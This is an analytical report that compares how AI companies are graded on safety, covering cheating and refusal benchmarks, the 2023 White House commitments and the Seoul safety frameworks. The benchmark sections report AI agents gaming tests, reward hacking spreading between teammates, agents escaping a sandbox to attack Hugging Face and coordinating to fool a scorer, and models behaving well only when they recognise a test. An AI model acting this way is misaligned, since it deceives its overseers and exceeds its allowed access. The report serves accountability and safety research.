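The requests come from four public test sets and one that Artificial Analysis wrote, which checks whether models still refuse when a request uses common tricks. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction and the abuse of children. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context. Artificial Analysis plans to add these later, and updates the scores on a public leaderboard as new models come out.

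Artificial Analysis tests a closed model through its developer's own service, including any filters the developer has added. It tests open-weight models without a separate filter, reasoning that a determined attacker would do the same. This puts companies that release open-weight models, such as Mistral, at a significant disadvantage. Mistral's complaint about the Index could apply here too, but this disadvantage reflects a real danger, because someone who downloads a model can leave the filter off.

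### Comparison with the company grades

The cheating results rank five companies in almost the same order as the July Index. OpenAI's best score was 0.8%, Anthropic's 4.1% and Google's 8.0%. Z.ai is fourth because it made one of the open-weight models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). xAI is last with 50.9%. The Index differs only in placing Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Two unrelated rankings of five companies would agree at least this closely only about one time in 24.

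The Index's reviewers finished months before the tracker existed, so they can't have copied its results. Perhaps companies with better policies build better-behaved agents. Or perhaps the richest companies can afford both good policies and good models, in which case the policies may have little effect on how the agents behave.

The agreement also depends on using each company's best model. If the worst one counts instead, Google falls from third place to last.

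FAR.AI's results match the Index's grades less closely. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, yet OpenAI's model withstood the attacks and Google's did not. xAI's Grok also failed and was weaker than Google's model, but the Index gives Google a far better grade than xAI.

Companies rank differently on other tests. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against these attacks, which one would not expect from the cheating results. So even within one testing firm's data, there is no single answer to which company's models are safest, and any overall score would depend on how much weight each kind of failure gets.

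### What the scenarios leave out

Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of what agents do at work. The UK government's AI Security Institute also looked for cheating, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports finding it in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that the five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that lead Gray Swan's table. The institute tested earlier models, so the companies may have reduced the problem since then. Models may also cheat more on hard cybersecurity puzzles than when tidying up files.

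Working in a group can change an agent's behaviour much more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted still cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

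Vaid used different tasks from Gray Swan, so GPT-6.2 Astra would not necessarily cheat as often as these figures suggest. But they do show that a low rate for an agent working alone is poor evidence about a team of agents. In July, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200, and says they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the scorer. Less than five months later, OpenAI models held the top four places in Gray Swan's cheating test. The newer models may well be better, but Gray Swan did not design the test to reproduce an incident like that one.

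A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Keeping the test items private stops a model from memorising them, but an unfamiliar scenario can still look artificial. The most capable models are probably the best at noticing this, so the error could be largest for the highest-scoring models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game tests of alignment, which check whether a model does what people intend. If customers start choosing models by their cheating scores, developers will have more reason to train for the score.

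### Ties between testers and developers

Gray Swan ranked OpenAI's models first, and the two companies are connected. Zico Kolter co-founded Gray Swan and sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. OpenAI named him chair of the board's safety and security committee in September 2024.

Gray Swan also has business ties. It pays for its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. A 2 December notice on the tracker mentions a "Meta credit" on the cheating benchmark, which may mean that Meta contributed to it.

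AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September that more than 100 people signed, offers a standard for comparison. It says that an AI company should not own or govern the evaluators who work inside it, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. Gray Swan tests from outside, so the letter does not strictly apply. If it did, the private evaluations would break the rule on other business unless they bring in very little money. The letter's wording would not cover Kolter's position, because it forbids a company to govern its evaluator and not the reverse, but the conflict of interest is much the same.

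The results show no obvious favouritism. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest, where members of the public attack models without knowing which is which. Google's strong results on prompt injection also count against a general bias towards OpenAI. But bias could still enter without anyone changing a score, through the choice of scenarios or decisions about what counts as cheating. Because the items are private, outsiders cannot rerun the test to see how much those choices matter.

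Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models, and industry partners identified the harms that the first version covers. Gray Swan was also a supporter, so the two December schemes are not entirely separate. FAR.AI, which describes itself as independent, also ranked OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google and xAI in its July test. That gives some support to Gray Swan's ranking, although FAR.AI tested older models for a different fault. A stronger check would be for an organisation with no stake in any developer to rerun a sample of Gray Swan's private scenarios.

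## How far companies kept their 2023 promises to the White House

Another way to grade a company is to check whether it did what it promised. The eight promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 suit this well, because many companies made the same ones and anyone can read the text. Seven companies signed in July. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) lists the eight that followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

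In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the public record for evidence that all 16 companies had kept their promises. The table summarizes each promise and gives the number of indicators the researchers drew from it and the companies' average score.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using both staff and outside experts | 3 | 35% |
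| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 3 | 23% (or 17%, see below) |
| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly what models can and cannot do | 7 | 64% |
| Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias | 4 | 55% |
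| Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

### How the scoring worked

The researchers took their 30 indicators from the wording of the promises. The promise on testing, for example, became three indicators: whether a company's own staff attack its models to find flaws (red-teaming), whether outside experts do so too, and whether the testing covers every risk on the White House's list. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question, and a company's score is the share of the 30 it meets.

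The researchers looked at one flagship model or product from each company as of 31 December 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave points only for evidence that the public could check. Two of them independently judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed every disagreement.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But a little over half of the final answers were yes, and two people answering yes at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so 76% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the promises.

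The White House also left it unclear which models the promises cover. The July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limits promises about particular models to those more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which includes GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares models with the company's own most advanced model. Both versions use the word "current" without fixing a date. If it means the date of release, not of signing, these promises would not apply to a July signatory whose new models were always less powerful than its rivals' models. Scoring one flagship model per company avoids having to decide which models are covered, but some companies may have earned or lost points on models that their promises never covered.

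### The scores

OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 52% in the conference paper and 53% in a longer version. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, but none had a lasting programme to help citizens understand the technology.

Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and only two cover rewards for finding flaws, so a company that publishes a lot has an advantage. Weighting the eight promises equally would lower the average to 49% and put Microsoft ahead of Google.

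The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score is 17% in the conference paper, with 11 companies scoring zero, and 23% in the longer version's table, with ten scoring zero. The difference is due entirely to how Palantir is scored. As far as the researchers know, Palantir does not develop frontier models. The conference paper gives it zero on all three indicators, while the longer version gives it full marks by default because it has no frontier model weights to protect. This change also raises Palantir's overall score from 37% to 47% without any new evidence about its security.

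The score for labelling AI-generated content is high for a similar reason. Eight companies earned all four points because their flagship models produce neither audio nor images. By a count of the published justifications, 36 of the 256 points awarded were automatic in this way. Excluding those items would lower the average from 53% to just under 50%.

### Why the early signatories did better

Six of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share safety research and information about risks. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. These differences alone do not show that signing early or joining the Forum made companies more careful.

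The figures don't show that joining the Forum led companies to keep more of their promises. All six Forum members were also early signatories, so the data barely separate the effect of membership from the effect of signing early. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. The members include some of the largest AI developers, which have the staff to write long technical reports and would probably publish them even without the Forum. Membership also earns points directly because it satisfies two of the information-sharing indicators, but the gap between members and other companies would still be about 30 points without those indicators.

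Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the promises better. To find out whether signing changed anything, someone would need to score the same companies on their documents from before July 2023 and compare these companies with similar ones that never signed.

### Scoring a vague promise

As part of the seventh promise, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who usually deal with abuse and harmful content. The White House did not define such a team or say how much power it needs or what would count as proof. "Empowering" suggests that the team should gain power, but there is no baseline for measuring the change.

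The scorers had to fill these gaps themselves. They required a company to explicitly name a trust and safety team and document that the team has enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Only two companies passed. Google's Trust and Safety team reviews products before launch, and Inflection's safety team can block malicious users. OpenAI failed despite having a Safety and Security Committee, because the scorers found no mention of a trust and safety team. Microsoft's responsible AI council and Cohere's Responsibility Council did not count either.

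Giving the point instead to any company with a named group responsible for AI safety or ethics would probably add OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere, Adobe, Apple and Scale AI to those that pass, raising the share of companies keeping this promise from 13% to 50%. A stricter scorer might require a case in which the team had delayed or stopped a launch. No company would then pass, because the evidence listed for Google and Inflection includes no such case.

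Either way, a company's total changes by only 3.3 percentage points. But three other indicators under the same promise are just as broad: advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit helpful steps without deducting points for steps that worked against the goal.

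Careful readers can disagree about more concrete promises too. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for rewarding outsiders, saying it had expanded the bounty to cover model issues. OpenAI may have changed its rules between the two assessments, though the page the researchers cite dates from 2023. If Transformer was right and the rules had not changed, OpenAI's score would drop to 77%, level with Google's and below Anthropic's.

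Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that the promise was so loosely worded that a bounty with many exclusions arguably complied. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's bounties all excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

### Broken, undisclosed or already under way

A company can miss a point because it broke a promise, or because it kept the promise and told nobody. It can also earn a point for something it would have done anyway. The total score does not distinguish between these cases.

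Public documents rarely prove that a company broke a promise, but the evidence about Meta comes close. The July text requires testers to give "significant attention" to whether a model can copy itself. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not test for this specifically, and instead tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be a precursor. If Meta's models were powerful enough for the promise to apply, Meta appears to have broken it. The September signatories agreed to a less demanding version, which requires attention to such risks only where they are relevant to the model.

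Meta lost one point for the failure. Adobe also lost a point on testing, in its case because it had red-teamed its image generator without making clear which risks it looked for. For the same reason, Salesforce got no points for the 19 internal exercises it had run.

A lack of disclosure is hardest to interpret when it concerns security. Google got no point for detecting insider threats because the researchers found no clear sign of such a programme for its Gemini models, but a company of its size probably has some defence against theft by its own employees. IBM sells protection of this kind to clients but has not disclosed whether it uses it for its own models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have a fair reason to keep their defences private. Even so, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so others could presumably disclose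 more.

Companies can also score well because of their documents even when their testing practices are poor. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, largely because of its system card for o1. Earlier in 2024, OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of another model, GPT-4o, into one week, according to a Washington Post story that Transformer cites. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The White House set no minimum length for testing, so a rushed week may still count as keeping the promise.

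Companies earned some points for things the pledges did not cause them to do. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a 2019 page about an industry task force. Meta earned two points for a climate research partnership and an AI training scheme that it had publicly described in 2022. Every company also has a commercial reason to advertise what its models can do. These actions are not evidence that signing a pledge changes behaviour, though customers may still be glad that companies take them.

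### The case for the pledges

Supporters mostly defended the pledges as a start. The White House itself called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, called them valuable in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but wrote that they had to lead to binding regulation. The law firm DWT argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding rules would take time, and that the pledges would meanwhile provide some accountability and perhaps a framework for later government action. A year later, several people told Transformer that the pledges had been faster and more flexible than legislation, and had let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules.

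The argument that voluntary commitments can be made faster than laws is convincing, since seven competitors agreed on one text about two years before California passed its frontier AI law. Flexibility is a more doubtful benefit. The companies could probably agree so quickly because the text was loose, but the looseness also makes it hard to tell who complied. The pledges may have been most useful as a draft for legislation. Anyone writing a law about trust and safety teams can now see that it needs to define the term and set a standard of proof.

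Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises state specific goals and the evidence that would show a company has met them. They also want promises tailored to each company or its role in the industry, so that a company with no model weights need not promise to protect them. The White House's 2024 pledges on image-based sexual abuse did something similar, giving Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. The researchers also want companies to report regularly and publicly on how they have kept each promise, in a form that others can verify.

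This would reduce both the vagueness and the silence. But readers could tell whether a company was already doing what it promised only if each company also published its existing practices on the day it signed.

### Whether the pledges still count in 2026

The pledges have no end date, and nothing in the text ties them to the Biden administration. Companies "intend" them to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues. Newer laws in some American states and in Europe cover some of those issues, but no American law covers all eight promises. The pledges therefore arguably still stand, although a stated intention is a weak basis for holding companies to them.

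In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported a finding by The Midas Project, a watchdog group, that Anthropic had deleted its 2023 White House commitments from its website. The deletion suggests that the commitments have weakened, though Jack Clark, a co-founder, said that Anthropic still intended to honour them.

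Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments as an example to other companies because it matched each promise to what the company had done. Anthropic updated the page on 23 July 2026, and it now lists related pledges under each practice, including the G7's code of conduct, the Seoul pledges and another Biden-era White House pledge, on image-based sexual abuse. These lists don't include the 2023 commitments. Anthropic may well be keeping them, since the page describes red-teaming, bug bounties and other work they call for.

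The Trump administration reached its own accord with AI developers in September 2026. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. All six signatories except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledges. The accord relies on independent audits, which could provide the verification that the 2023 pledges lacked if the auditors publish their findings.

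Outsiders cannot score companies against the administration's framework for testing models before release, because its text is secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only participating companies would know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the most important technology in the world should not have "secret, voluntary rules".

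## What companies' safety frameworks commit them to

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten months after the first White House pledges, 16 AI companies made more specific promises to the British and South Korean governments. They agreed to decide in advance how much danger from a model would be too much, and to publish the rules they would follow as a model approached that point. Most of them now have such a safety framework, but the frameworks differ a good deal in what they require.

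### The Seoul promises

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, lists eight commitments. They centre on thresholds, the points at which a severe risk from a model would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. Each company promised to set these thresholds, monitor how close its models were to them, and explain how it would keep risk below them. It may continue developing and releasing a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company must not develop or deploy the model at all.

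Several clauses that look minor matter to a grader. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of situations they would find intolerable. They may change their approach but have to give their reasons publicly. A definition at the end adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should be able to make that assessment. Companies can withhold details that would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial information, though they should still share these with trusted parties such as their own governments.

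The signatories also endorsed eight practices that match the White House promises almost item by item, including red-teaming, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. The thresholds and the promise to halt were new. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, particularly welcomed the promise to halt, but told Computer Weekly that regulation would have to accompany it (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

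### Who published a framework

The companies had until the next summit, in France, to publish their safety frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, took 10 February 2025 as the deadline and released grades for all 16 companies nine days later. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. The group also found every company's risk thresholds vague.

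By March, METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks, ten from the original signatories and two from Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. So at least four of the ten companies that fell short had a framework by then. xAI published only a draft in February and its final version in August, six months late.

No new company has joined METR's list since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that have not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM and Samsung are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

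In June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), however, had listed Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented. Alibaba and DeepSeek have no framework either, but they did not sign the Seoul commitments. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai all signed a separate set of Chinese safety commitments in 2024.

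A published framework may also fall short of what the company promised. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which of the twelve documents contain capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Only six contain all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's contains none. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk, so a framework without capability thresholds may still comply, but one with no conditions for halting seems less likely to.

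Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The framework has now reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026. Meta published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* the same month, adding loss of control to the two dangers its earlier framework covered, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's framework from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025 were still current in June 2026.

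### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed reading of these documents is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from a model of good risk management that three of the researchers had helped to write and that borrows from nuclear power, aviation and banking. A score of 100% would therefore mean meeting the standard SaferAI thinks a mature, dangerous industry should meet, which no AI company claims to do.

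The criteria fall into four dimensions, which count equally:

- **Risk identification** covers whether a company lists known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept, and whether it has turned that into thresholds someone can measure.
- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards themselves and the checks that they still work.
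- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for merely acknowledging it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and up to 100% for an exemplary one. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The researchers published a reason for each of the 780 scores, with supporting quotations, so companies and sceptics can dispute any of them. Readers can't check the AI Safety Index reviewers' scores in this way.

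| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
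| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic and OpenAI are one point apart, which is too little to mean much when each score involves judgement. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, comes third. SaferAI discloses in the study that it helped write G42's framework, so it was partly grading its own work when it scored G42.

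The last row describes a hypothetical company that adopts, for each criterion, the best provision any of the twelve has written. It would score 54%, three times the median. (The study's abstract gives 51%, apparently because its summary lists the best possible analysis score as 28%, while the detailed results list 39%.) This helps answer the complaint that SaferAI's standard is unrealistic, since at least one company has already put each provision in writing.

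On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the study places at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may face less pressure to act on what they write. A company whose models are nowhere near a dangerous capability gives up little by promising to stop when they reach it.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, using SaferAI's indicators, ranked the five frontier companies' frameworks in almost the same order, with only Google DeepMind and Meta swapped. But they gave Anthropic a B-, which sounds much better than 34%. Anthropic had since revised its framework, though different grading standards probably explain more of the difference. The ranking seems fairly robust, but the scores depend on what a grader thinks companies should be able to do by now.

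Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025. SaferAI updated the ratings again in July 2026. The scores in the table are for the 2025 documents, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced theirs.

### One commitment, written two ways

Vagueness costs a framework points because it leaves outsiders with nothing to check. An if-then commitment shows this best. Here is an invented one about biological weapons, in wording typical of the weaker frameworks:

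> If a model shows capabilities that could contribute to severe biological harm, we will apply safeguards as appropriate and may consider delaying deployment.

And here is the same commitment with a measurable threshold, a specific safeguard and a named decision-maker. The numbers are also invented.

> Before release, an outside laboratory will ask 200 volunteers with no biology training to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. Half will use the model and half will use only a search engine. If the success rate with the model is at least 10 percentage points higher, we will not release it until an outside tester has tried 1,000 attacks on its filter and no more than ten have worked. The chief risk officer decides whether we have met these conditions, and the chief executive cannot overrule a refusal. We will publish the results of both tests within 30 days of the tests.

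| An outsider's question | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached the threshold? | No way to tell, because "severe" has no measure and almost anything "could contribute" | Compare the published difference with 10 points |
| Is the safeguard good enough? | Any filter the company thinks appropriate will do | Count the successful attacks |
| Who is responsible? | "We" | The chief risk officer |
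| What would break the promise? | Almost nothing, since releasing the model at once with a weak filter would be consistent with it | Releasing too early, or publishing nothing within 30 days |

Under the second version, a filter that let through 2% of attacks would pass the test only about one time in a hundred. But a commitment can be easy to check without being strict. If the company had set the threshold at 60 points instead of 10, an outsider could check it just as easily, but it would protect hardly anyone. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their scores, which measure whether a framework has the required parts, not whether the company designed them well.

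No company's framework is as complete as the second version, but some contain parts of it. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is met when a jump in ability like the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Naver promises to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance grows sixfold. Google DeepMind ties its security measures to the scale of security levels published by the research organisation RAND.

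Other companies have made their wording vaguer. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind described one threshold as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 uses "historical rates" for the comparison and omits the example of doubling. Version 2.0 also named three internal councils involved in oversight, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute reports that it is still unclear which body inside the company could halt a release without the executives' consent. xAI's draft framework committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, but under the final version it "may" do so.

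Companies differ on how much harm counts as "severe". Anthropic's second policy document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. xAI's threshold for malicious use is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A biological attack that killed 500 people would count as severe at Anthropic and xAI but might not at OpenAI.

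Whether a model crosses a risk threshold also depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and that baseline is fixed. Meta's 2025 threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so whether Meta's model crossed it could depend on what other developers had released.

Most frameworks are weakest on safeguards. No company scores above 10% for setting a measurable standard that its protections against misuse must meet, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. Companies do much better at naming decision-makers, and ten of the twelve score at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether a model goes ahead. But the person who makes the final decision is usually the one who stands to gain most from a release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations,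 but the company's leaders can decide without the group and can accept whatever risk remains.

### What the frameworks leave out

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, and a complete one specifies both a severity and a probability. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a yearly chance below 1% of causing more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve companies has stated its tolerance in this form, and all score below 25% for defining it. OpenAI and xAI give severities without probabilities. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is therefore compatible with accepting a one-in-ten yearly chance of an event that kills 2,000 people, which means 200 expected deaths a year, or only a one-in-a-million chance, which means one expected death every 500 years.

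Unless a company states how much risk it will tolerate, outsiders cannot judge whether its thresholds are too high or its safeguards too weak. A threshold should mark the point where a model's risk would exceed that tolerance without further safeguards, and the safeguards should bring the risk back below it.

Nearly all the companies also lack a process for finding dangers that are not yet on their lists. Nine of the twelve score zero for this, and the other three score at most 10%. Most frameworks cover two to four familiar categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI set up a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and warned that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", but Stelling and colleagues found no such process in the version they scored. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that neither of Anthropic's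 two policy documents specified how the company would look for new kinds of risk before a release.

Internal auditors check whether a company's processes work as intended, and they are useful because they don't report to the people who run those processes. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, score zero on internal audit. Microsoft scores highest, with 50%, because its existing internal audit covers its framework, although it's unclear whether the auditors look at AI risks or only at whether staff followed the procedure. Anthropic promised a review by an outside party about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a report on a model's dangers without checking whether the report was right.

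Eight companies also score zero on whether they have a senior executive whose job is AI risk. Anthropic is the clear exception, at 75%. In the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions to train and release models and made sure that staff carried out the policy. Anthropic does not get full marks because it is unclear whether the officer makes the risky decisions or challenges them. Banks try to separate those two jobs because someone who has approved a decision is poorly placed to object to it.

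Companies' plans for preventing a loss of control mostly describe research they intend to do, and the median score for these plans is 6%. All twelve companies score zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so an evaluator who finds a serious problem may need the company's permission to publish it.

### The case for loose wording

Companies can reasonably say in their defence that nobody yet knows how to measure these dangers well. Microsoft writes in its framework that it describes its thresholds in words to stay flexible while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. Cohere left out the danger of AI acting autonomously, saying that studies of it lack mature methods.

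The invented commitment above illustrates the problem. Suppose 20% of volunteers succeed with a search engine, and the model truly raises this to 30%. With 100 people in each group, the measured difference would fall below 10 points almost half the time by chance, and the company could then release a dangerous model without breaking its commitment. A larger trial would help, but it would cost more and take longer, and the volunteers would still be doing a stand-in for the real task.

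Precise rules can also become outdated. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and a month later xAI published its final framework without them. xAI may have removed a limit because its model had crossed it, or the tests behind the thresholds may have turned out to be poor measures of danger, in which case dropping the thresholds was sensible. Outsiders cannot tell which, because xAI did not clearly explain the change, although the Seoul text included a request for this kind of explanation. Anthropic's 2026 revision was a bigger change in substance, but the company published long reasons for it that critics could examine.

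The defence therefore justifies changing a threshold, with reasons, more than it justifies never setting one. It also does little to explain the gaps in governance. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk executives and internal auditors for decades, so an AI company can appoint them without any new science. SaferAI's scores are consistent with this. In risk analysis, where the methods are immature, the companies' best provisions combined score only 39%. In governance they score 75%, but the median company scores 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap in risk analysis may exist because the methods still have to be invented, while the gap in governance may exist because companies haven't adopted existing practices.

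They also point out that loose wording does little harm if a framework is a working document in which a company learns to manage unfamiliar risks, but defeats the purpose if regulators and the public are to hold the company to it. They judge that the current frameworks are better suited to the first use. Companies may have little wish to change this, particularly now that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to promise less.

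### From the document to the company

SaferAI scored what companies had written and took it at face value. Its scores would therefore be too low for a company with careful staff but a thin document, and too high for one that doesn't follow its strong document. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) likewise warns that implementation "can be mixed".

xAI shows how far the two can come apart. Its framework included a commitment to share the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 without a system card. A few months later the Future of Life Institute listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", the same status as Anthropic's and a better one than OpenAI's. For both companies, the evidence for that status was the company's own answer to the institute's survey.

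## How competition and regulation shape what a company does

Even a complete record of what a company did would be weak evidence of how much it cares about safety. A careful company may skip a safeguard because adopting it would drive too many customers to rivals that skip it, and a careless company may adopt the same safeguard because the law requires it.

### A model of one safeguard

Suppose a company is deciding whether to adopt a costly safeguard, such as three extra months of testing before each release. In a simple model, the company adopts it if

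R + pF ≥ c + L

- R is the value the company places on safety and on its reputation for safety.
- pF is the expected penalty for not adopting the safeguard: the chance of a penalty (p) times its size (F).
- c is what the safeguard costs.
- L is the business the company would lose to rivals that skip it.

The table applies this to two companies, one with R = 5 and one with R = 35. All the numbers are invented and in the same unit, say millions of dollars.

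| Situation | c | L | pF | R needed to adopt | Company with R = 5 | Company with R = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
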